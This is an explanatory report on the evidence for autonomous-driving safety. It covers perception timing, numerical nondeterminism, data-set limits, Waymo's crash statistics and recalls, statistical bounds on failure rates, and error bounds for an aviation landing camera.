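Measurement alone can't rule out a rare stall. If a vehicle freezes for a second once every ten hours on average, fifty minutes of timing would have about an 8 per cent chance of including a freeze. According to Yano and Azumi, a safety margin on top of the longest measured time may still be too small, while a limit calculated by assuming that every bad coincidence occurs is too pessimistic to be useful. The compromise is a probabilistic limit, which specifies how often a program may exceed a given time. Like a perception error bound, it holds only if the test conditions resemble those on the road. Yano and Azumi suggest calculating the part of the delay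 that depends on the scene, for instance from the number of objects, and treating only the rest as random.

They conclude that a driving system will occasionally miss a deadline. Autoware therefore keeps duplicates of some localisation, planning and control programs for a "minimal-risk manoeuvre", an emergency stop that needs no fresh view of the road. With this design, developers must prove that the computer detects an approaching miss early enough to stop, without stopping needlessly, and that the stop itself always runs on time.

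### When the same input gives a different answer

Parallel arithmetic weakens testers' usual assumption that a program that passed a test would pass it again. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary between parallel runs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

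A GPU divides each sum among many threads. If several threads add to the same memory location, their additions happen in an effectively random order, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains. Many GPU programs avoid this, and repeated runs on one device usually give the same result. But different generations of GPU may divide the same sum differently, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

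The differences are usually tiny. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran one small image classifier on one chip with two sets of arithmetic routines. The 32-bit outputs differed slightly on all 1,000 images, but no image changed class. Small differences can cause problems when software has to choose between nearly equal numbers. A detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025), different hardware ordered boxes with tied scores differently, so different boxes were kept. Sorting tied boxes by position fixed the problem.

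Converting a network to run on the vehicle's computer can change its decisions while barely changing its accuracy. Developers often store the network's numbers as 8-bit integers to save time and memory. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) compared converted networks with their originals on 7,854 images. All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision preserved every decision. Four 8-bit conversions of image classifiers kept almost the same accuracy but changed 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of decisions. One of them corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points.

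Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that 8-bit arithmetic gave identical outputs on all the ARM processors they tried. A network converted to 8-bit can therefore behave the same way across a fleet but still differ from the original that its developers tested. The obvious precaution is to repeat the tests after conversion. For a quick check, Rane picked the 200 images on which the original network was least confident. Testing with these images detected every conversion that changed at least 0.5 per cent of decisions. The networks classified photographs and sentences, so the percentages may not carry over to driving detectors.

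### Scoring an estimate when it arrives

Benchmarks normally compare a detector's output with the image it came from, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) instead compares the output with the world at the time the output is used. At each labelled moment t, its test scores the latest output the detector had finished before t against the labels for t. A detector that needs 200 ms can therefore locate a fast object correctly only by predicting where it will be.

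Average precision scores a detector from 0 to 100 on how well it finds objects, places boxes accurately and avoids false detections. On city driving video, the best score fell from 38.0 under the usual test to 6.2 under the streaming test. Tracking objects, forecasting their positions and choosing more carefully which frames to process raised it to 17.8. Waiting for a fresh frame was sometimes better than starting on one that would soon be out of date. Later detectors scored much higher. *StreamYOLO* (2022), which predicts ahead, reached 42.3 with larger images and extra training data.

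Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, extended the test to three-dimensional detection from several cameras. They point out that an estimate can be twice as old as the processing time. If a network takes time τ per frame, the result from a frame captured at time 0 arrives at τ, and the vehicle relies on it until the next result arrives at 2τ. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, the detector StreamPETR processed 2.1 frames a second, so its estimates could be 0.95 seconds old. A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels 29 metres in that time. StreamPETR's streaming score was 29.9 on the Orin and 39.1 on a desktop graphics card.

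Peng and colleagues' own detector predicts each object's path and corrects for the delay. On the Orin, it scored 35.3 at 1.8 frames a second, higher than the 33.4 scored by a version without this prediction that was sped up to 3.4 frames a second.

However, using prediction to compensate for a known delay makes certification depend on an assumption about how things move. The vehicle can correct quite accurately for its own movement because it measures its speed and heading, but it cannot measure what a pedestrian will do next. In Tempe, the software predicted the wrong path for a woman it had detected.

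### Late messages and shared perception

Messages can also go missing inside the vehicle. He and Shi found that Fast DDS, a common ROS 2 message system, lost 2.0 per cent of messages with one receiver and 2.4 per cent with ten on a small Jetson computer receiving 30 camera frames a second. At 2 per cent, the receiver loses a frame every 1.7 seconds on average. A single loss matters little because it makes the latest image only 33 ms older, but losses may come in runs, which an average doesn't show. Resending lost messages would preserve every frame but could delay newer ones. He and Shi's system instead overwrites old frames, so a slow receiver always gets the newest complete one.

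Sensor data can also arrive on time but describe different moments. If fusion software combines a lidar sweep with a camera image taken 50 ms later, a car closing at 30 metres a second will have come 1.5 metres closer in that time. The software may then attach the camera's label to the wrong lidar points.

Radio links make long delays more likely. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a small test vehicle that receives commands over Wi-Fi. The link's delay was 3.4 ms at the median and 234.6 ms at worst, and it contributed more than any computation to the longest delays between camera and motor.

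Sharing perception between vehicles could reveal a pedestrian behind a parked van, but raw data are too large for current vehicle radios. A lidar needs about 240 megabits per second, while the standard links offer a few tens, according to *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data* (2025). Sending data to a remote data centre runs into similar limits. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) estimates 50 to 200 megabits per second for compressed sensor data, or 10 to 25 if the vehicle does the first stage of perception itself. Schafhalter and colleagues write the total time for a remote network as

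T = computing time + round-trip time + S / b,

where S is the amount of data and b the bandwidth. One uncompressed image of 1920 by 1280 pixels contains 59 million bits. At 100 megabits per second, the target for 5G uploads, sending it takes 0.59 seconds before any computing starts. Their system therefore keeps a network running on board and uses the remote one only when its answer can arrive in time.

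A list of detected objects is much smaller, but the receiving vehicle has to place those objects on its own map. Suppose the sender sees a car at distance d, its heading is wrong by an angle θ in radians, and the message takes time Δt while the car moves at speed u. The resulting position error can be as large as

uΔt + dθ,

plus any error in the two vehicles' own positions. For a car 50 metres away moving at 15 metres a second, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a heading error of one degree give 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 metres. That could put the car in the wrong lane or make it appear twice, once from each vehicle's sensors. Accurate timestamps let the receiver correct for the delay, though only by predicting how the car moved in the meantime.

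### Data sets as evidence

When developers support a safety claim with test results, the test data become part of the evidence, and the number of images can exaggerate how much evidence they provide. Peng and colleagues tested on 35,364 frames from nuScenes, the public driving data set. The frames come from 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, so they cover 50 minutes of driving. Because neighbouring frames are almost identical, the effective sample for a question such as how well a detector works in rain is closer to 150 than to 35,364.

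Labelling every frame by hand is expensive, so developers often use a slower, more accurate network instead. Li and colleagues compared such automatic labels with human ones. Detectors ranked almost identically under both, with a correlation of 0.9925 between the scores, but the scores differed in value. Automatic labels are therefore good enough for choosing between detectors, but not for bounding a detector's error, which requires an accurate absolute score.

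Errors in the labels also limit how low that figure can go. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. Let e be the detector's true error rate, d the rate at which it disagrees with the labels, and ℓ the share of labels that are wrong. Each time the detector is wrong, either it disagrees with a correct label or the label is wrong too. Therefore

e ≤ d + ℓ.

If 1 per cent of labels are wrong and a detector agrees with every label, a tester can conclude only that the detector's error rate is at most 1 per cent. Labelling more images in the same way does not lower this limit. Assuming that the detector and the labels err independently helps little, because a perfect detector would then disagree with 1 per cent of labels, and one that errs once in 10,000 images would disagree with 1.0098 per cent. To tell them apart, a tester would have to know the label error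 rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Checking each disagreement between detector and label by hand removes many label errors, but it misses cases where both are wrong in the same way. These cases are especially likely when a similar network produced the labels, or when the human labeller could not see a pedestrian in the dark either.

Developers also need to record exactly which data and which network a result refers to. Rane made two 8-bit versions of the same network that differed only in the 256 images used to set the number ranges, and they disagreed on 3.4 per cent of decisions. Retraining doesn't recover a lost network. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 training runs on the same data produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Simulated tests can vary as well. *Detecting and Mitigating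 Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a finding by Osikowicz and colleagues that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, may give different results when repeated.

Even a large, well-labelled data set covers only part of the operational design domain. Suppose developers describe each scene by ten attributes, such as lighting, weather, road surface and the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and give each attribute five values. There are then

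5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. If every one of the 35,364 nuScenes test frames showed a different combination, they would cover 0.36 per cent of the total. Some combinations can't occur, but someone has to decide which. A more modest goal is to include every pair of values. There are 45 pairs of attributes with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in all, and fewer than a hundred well-chosen images could contain them. Such a set could still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as dark clothing, a wet road and oncoming headlights. It would also be far too small to measure a failure rate.

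Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, offers a way to decide what to test first. Hüger, who works for the vehicle software company CARIAD, calls it RISC, short for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. Engineers list dangerous conditions, with suggestions from a language model, and write a simple rule for finding each one in the data, such as low brightness for night. The frames that match a rule form a slice. Each slice gets a weight based on

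severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability,

where overreliance is the risk that good average results make people trust the system too much. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices. For example, a frame with a small pedestrian (0.15), a crowd (0.08) and a person close to a vehicle (0.23) scores 0.46.

Hüger applied this to 1,000 frames of road video and selected the 200 with the highest scores. A small pedestrian detector had a critical failure in 98.5 per cent of them, against 34.0 per cent of 200 random frames. Much of that gain follows from the definition of a critical failure as a missed pedestrian in a frame that belongs to at least one slice. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames belonged to one, so critical failures could be expected in no more than about 37 per cent of a random selection. The detector was also very weak and missed 87 per cent of the pedestrians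 in the selected frames. It is harder to say how well the method would find failures in a detector that seldom fails, which matters more for certification.

The reporting rule, under which testers must state which slices have too few examples to support a conclusion, may be the more useful part. Here the 1,000 frames included two at night and three with glare. The selection left out all three glare frames, probably because it gave higher weight to small pedestrians. An assessor who reads that would know not to accept a claim about either condition.

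### What faster chips and more data would change

Better engineering can remove much of the delay. In *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025), changing the order in which programs ran kept the longest delay along a simulated Autoware lidar path below 25 ms, a 63 per cent improvement on the standard scheduler. Faster processors also reduce computing time.

Developers tend to use that gain to run larger networks, though. Schafhalter and colleagues compare detectors from the EfficientDet family. Going from the smallest to the largest raises average precision from 34.3 to 54.4, but increases the operations needed per image from 2.5 billion to 410 billion. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed several large driving models on board a vehicle against a deadline of 1.2 seconds. DriveVA took a median of 1.50 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 30 metres a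 second travels 45 metres. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by 4 ms once the timing included input and output handling.

Unlimited hardware would not have removed the loss that Li and colleagues measured. When they simulated a computer with as many GPUs as the software could use, the streaming score rose only from 17.8 to 20.3, because each frame still took time to process. A faster chip also does not help prove a worst-case delay if its programs still share memory. Separate hardware for the emergency stop would help more, but it would require more space, power and money.

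Quadrupling the number of independent scenes halves the statistical uncertainty in an error rate, and targeted collection can fill an obvious gap, such as the shortage of night frames in Hüger's sample, which had only two. But the limit set by wrong labels remains until someone improves the labels, and the number of attribute combinations grows faster than any collection effort. Adding one attribute with five values multiplies the number of combinations by five, so keeping the same number of examples per combination takes about five times as much data. Ordinary driving also adds mostly ordinary scenes. If a condition appears in 0.2 per cent of frames, as night did in Hüger's sample, collecting 10,000 examples of it takes about five million frames.

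## Waymo's fleet and the limits of evidence from miles driven

Driving on public roads tests the whole vehicle in whatever conditions arise, whereas a labelled data set tests perception on images that someone chose. Crashes can also be counted without labelling any images. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes more of this road evidence than its competitors. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

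### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability p on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it completes n miles without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

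After 1,000 miles without a failure, for example, the limit is 3 failures per 1,000 miles. Doubling the distance halves the limit. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. The rule also applies to hours, landings or labelled test images, if they are independent and the failure rate stays the same.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that an autonomous vehicle does no worse takes

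3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If the vehicle's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, confirming that it was lower would take about 5 billion miles for an even chance of success and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. More common outcomes need much less driving. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

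Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, is much harder to demonstrate. It would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one vehicle. A fleet of 4,488, the number of vehicles Waymo recalled in November 2026, would need 76 years of continuous driving. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also ruled out the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because that calculation assumes the programs fail independently, and confirming the assumption would take just as much testing.

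### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
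|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

The differences are much too large to be due to chance. Even the top of the interval for serious crashes is less than a sixth of the human rate. The comparison counts every crash, whoever caused it. The gap varies a good deal by crash type. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. They would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88.

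The human rates come from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight them towards the districts where its cars drive most. This is fairer than a city-wide average, but it greatly affects the comparison because dense districts generally have more crashes per mile. The researchers also raise the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. They don't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

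The mileage data still don't allow an adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but that can't explain much of the result, because the measure includes people outside the car and the airbag figures show a similar reduction. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing typical driving. Attentive, sober drivers would be a harder benchmark to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles.

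*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers removed duplicate records and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4 per cent higher in Austin.

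The institute therefore agrees with Waymo about injuries but finds a smaller advantage for crashes in general. Its main criticism of the federal data is that companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

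### What the fleet can and cannot bound

Waymo has now driven enough miles on city streets to show that its average rates of injuries, airbag deployments and serious crashes are well below the human rates. The evidence for individual cities is less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so the 3/n rule gives upper limits of 0.04, 0.14 and 0.35 per million miles, compared with human rates of 0.15, 0.17 and 0.22. Waymo's advantage is clear in Los Angeles and borderline in Austin, but its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta are too few to show one.

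Waymo does not report deaths separately because they are still too rare for a statistically significant comparison over the miles it has driven. If its cars had been involved in no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper limit on the death rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. One death would raise the limit to 1.7, and two would raise it to 2.3. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it includes freeways and country roads.

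Waymo's fleet could fairly soon have driven far enough to show that its death rate is lower than the national human rate. EVwire reported in spring 2026 that the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. Suppose its true death rate is 80 per cent below the human rate. At about 580 million miles, it could have up to two deaths and still show a lower rate, and it would have an 87 per cent chance of staying within that limit. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027. A large fleet can drive this far after launch, with the public on the road, though Kalra and Paddock were right that a developer can't do so beforehand.

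Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few to show that its fleet meets aviation's standard for catastrophic failures. At an average of 25 mph, they take about 10.9 million hours to drive. Even with no catastrophic failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, almost 300 times the aviation figure.

Waymo decides whether to release new software through an internal process supported by a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. It uses the crash record to check that process and does not present the record as grounds for release. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can provide some evidence about deaths without waiting for deaths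 to occur, but the results depend on how well the simulation reproduces perception.

### The recalls

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it can fix the defect with a software update. Waymo's filings describe what its cars did and sometimes explain why.

| Recall | What the cars did | Likely source of the fault | Remedy |
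|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped for a bus, then drove on too early | Prediction and planning | Software update, November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed, then drove into standing water | Probably planning | Operational changes from 20 April |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Drove into construction zones at speed | Perception, planning or both | Software update, June 2026 |
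| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Unclear | Unfinished in late November; no freeway driving |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | Collided after an officer was hidden from view | Unclear | Software update, 6 November |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the software on 29 June.

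The Phoenix incidents look like perception failures, because the cars didn't recognise the signs. The Bay Area incidents are harder to classify. Waymo told NHTSA that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A car may have perceived the cones correctly but judged something else to be the greater danger, or it may have detected each cone without inferring that together they closed the lane. A test that scores cones one at a time would find no error in either case. The June update addressed both possibilities and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

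Closed-lane incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), two incidents prompted the decision. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

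Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody overtakes and a gap opens in front of them. Drivers who have never seen the manoeuvre will usually work out that they should stay behind. The robotaxi may have detected the police cars correctly without correctly interpreting what they were doing.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time that year Waymo had halted freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from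 the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent fix.

The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. The fault could lie in perception, if the car lost track of the officer, or in planning, if it kept track of the officer but stopped acting on the instruction. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded its earlier data on a pedestrian when it reclassified her. Software must also retain information that isn't in the latest image if it is to keep following an instruction from someone who is briefly out of sight.

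### Why the average does not show these failures

The crash record and the recalls are compatible, partly because they measure different things. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, so even a crash in a freeway construction zone would not affect it.

Suppose the comparison did include freeways, and one mile in 10,000 ran through construction. The fleet would have driven about 27,000 such miles out of 271.3 million. If its serious crash rate there were ten times the average human rate, or 2.1 per million miles, the expected number of crashes would be

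27,130 × 2.1 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.06.

Even if the fleet's rate of serious crashes in construction zones were a hundred times the human average, it would have a 57 per cent chance of having none there. Applying the 3/n rule to the construction-zone miles alone gives an upper limit of about 110 serious crashes per million miles, more than 500 times the human average. The fleet's excellent overall record is therefore almost no evidence of how safely it drives in construction zones.

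Counting incursions gives much more information than waiting for crashes, but a regulator deciding whether road workers are safe needs the rate per lane closure rather than per mile. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, so the 11 reported incidents amount to one every 2 million miles. Those incidents would mean that the cars entered about 1 per cent of the closed lanes they met if they met 1,000 in that time, but 11 per cent if they met 100.

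The incidents also undermine the assumption that miles are independent. All 13 spring incidents occurred on three days. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake. Seven cars entering the same kind of closure on one day therefore provide little more information about how often the software fails than one car would, though each additional car is another chance to hit someone. Likewise, a thousand clean trips past one well-marked closure are not a thousand independent tests.

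### The heavy tail

Road closures are fairly common, and engineers can collect examples of them. Many other situations are so rare that a fleet may never encounter the same one twice. Together, these rare situations can still cause much of the risk, a pattern engineers call a heavy tail. How much engineers can learn from a fleet's failures depends on how heavy the tail is.

Imagine two cities where a robotaxi meets a situation it can't handle once every 100,000 miles. In the first city, there are ten kinds of such situation, each occurring once per million miles. After 10 million miles, the fleet has had about 100 failures and has almost certainly met all ten kinds, so engineers who fix each one remove all the risk. In the second city, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After the same distance, the fleet has also had about 100 failures, but nearly all are different,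 so fixing every one removes only about 0.1 per cent of the risk.

The two fleets have the same failure rate before the repairs, so engineers can't tell them apart by mileage alone, but they can by how often failures repeat. A standard estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that the probability of the next event being of a new kind equals the share of observed events whose kind has been seen only once. If 95 of 100 failures are unique, the next one has roughly a 95 per cent chance of being of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide failures into kinds. A missed ramp sign in Phoenix and a misread row of cones in the Bay Area might count as one kind, "closed freeway lane", or as two.

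The recalls support both readings. The repeated incursions suggest a common problem that engineers should be able to find and fix. But two rounds of corrective measures didn't remove it, which would make sense if "closed lane" covers a great many arrangements of cones, signs, trucks and police cars. Hogan expects engineers to work through such situations recall by recall, which is reasonable for the first city but would be very slow for the second.

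### When the software or the road changes

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same for all n miles. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and points out that their argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo's software has changed many times, and so have the places where its cars drive.

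Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a software change can invalidate evidence from earlier miles. The cars had for some time had a feature designed to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, when some cars had stopped for a school bus, the software calculated that they were in its way, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Miles driven before the release could not have revealed this fault, because it did not exist yet.

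Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and knew of 12 citations linked to the fault. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

A new type of road can have the same effect without any change in the software. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers. Its years of city driving included few ramp closures or lanes that end in a row of cones at 65 mph. A city record is evidence about the tasks the two settings share, such as staying in lane and braking for a slower car, but even these are harder at higher speeds.

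The strictest response is to restart the count with every release. A release that stays in use for eight weeks at 4 million miles a week covers 32 million miles. With no serious crashes, the limit would be 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human rate of 0.21, so the fleet could show an advantage for each release. Even with no deaths, the limit would be 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate, so the fleet could not show that a single release causes fewer deaths than human drivers.

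Waymo instead pools all its driverless miles. It argues that dividing them would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking routinely pool systems from several manufacturers. Recent software also carries more weight as the fleet grows, and about a fifth of the total miles come from the second quarter of 2026. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far. But an assessor deciding on the next release can rely on the pooled average only if the new software resembles the old.

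### Carrying old evidence over

Most engineers would consider it absurd to discard all earlier evidence, since a new release usually shares most of its code and training data with the last. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to keep some of that evidence. The assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate, based on earlier versions, simulation and the quality of the engineering, and updates it as the new version accumulates miles.

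The weakness is the starting belief, because an optimistic one can produce an optimistic answer from very few miles. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others at City, University of London helped to develop, asks the assessor for much less. The assessor might state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. To test whether the rate is below a limit b, it places the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the rest just above b. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the vehicle meets the limit is at least

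θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)).

If b is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 76 million miles without a death, far fewer than the 275 million that the 3/n rule requires. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent needs about 300 million, slightly more than the rule. Prior evidence reduces the miles needed only if it is already strong, and for learned perception, strong prior evidence is what developers find hardest to produce.

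A similar calculation applies to a software update. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that the old version met a limit and 98 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, they can be at least

95 + 98 − 100 = 93 per cent

sure that the new one meets it. After five such updates without fresh evidence, the figure falls to 85 per cent. New miles can restore some of the lost confidence, as can tests aimed at whatever the update changed.

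The second figure is difficult to justify, though, because "no worse" refers to the overall rate. The August 2025 release may have reduced crashes across the fleet while making the cars worse at waiting for stopped school buses. An assessor concerned with children's safety at bus stops would need a separate estimate for that setting, based on counts of encounters and failures there.

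## Runway and railway-signal detectors and statistical bounds on their errors

Waymo's crash record measures a whole vehicle after launch, but a developer can gather statistical evidence earlier by testing a perception network on labelled images and calculating how much worse it might do on new ones. European and American aviation authorities studied this approach with a landing camera between 2019 and 2021. Researchers in the French rail and aircraft industries have since tried a related method, conformal prediction, which puts a safety margin around each object a detector finds.

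### A landing camera as a test case

In July 2019, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up developing autonomous flight software, began a joint study of neural networks, using the example of a system that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera. They published it in March 2020. EASA described the study as a first major step towards defining "learning assurance", which relies on evidence about a network's data, training and testing. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a second study that the partners completed in 2021, continued the work with a camera system for detecting other aircraft.

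Daedalean also worked on the landing system with the FAA, and *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes it. One network finds the runway in the camera image. Another takes the cropped image and estimates six quantities, such as the point where the runway's edges would converge, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Conventional software converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining noisy measurements with a model of motion, then smooths the result.

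In March 2021, a Cessna 182 carrying the system flew 18 approaches in Florida. The system temporarily lost guidance on two approaches during the first flight. On the second flight, its guidance was slightly inaccurate because the runway database contained incorrect data. A bound on the networks' errors would not have covered the database fault.

### What a generalisation bound says

A network can score well on its training images by memorising them. A generalisation bound limits how much worse it can do on new images from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample of images, where δ is small, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than a margin ε. In slides on the 2020 study, EASA calls this guarantee a crucial characteristic of learning assurance.

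The simplest bound uses an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For a fixed network and n independent test images,

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.001, the margin is √(6.91 / 20,000) = 0.0186, or about 1.9 percentage points. If the network gets 0.5 per cent of the test images wrong, a tester can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that its true error rate is at most 2.4 per cent.

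The formula doesn't depend on the network's design, so it works for any network. But a margin of 0.01 percentage points would take 345 million images. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser limit than necessary when errors are rare, because it allows for as much random variation as if the network were wrong half the time. If the network makes no errors on 10,000 images, the 3/n rule gives a much lower limit. At 99.9 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 6.9, so the limit is 0.07 per cent.

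The word "fixed" matters too. If developers try several networks on the same test images and keep the best, the winner may owe part of its score to luck. To allow for a choice among k networks, the margin becomes

√((ln k + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

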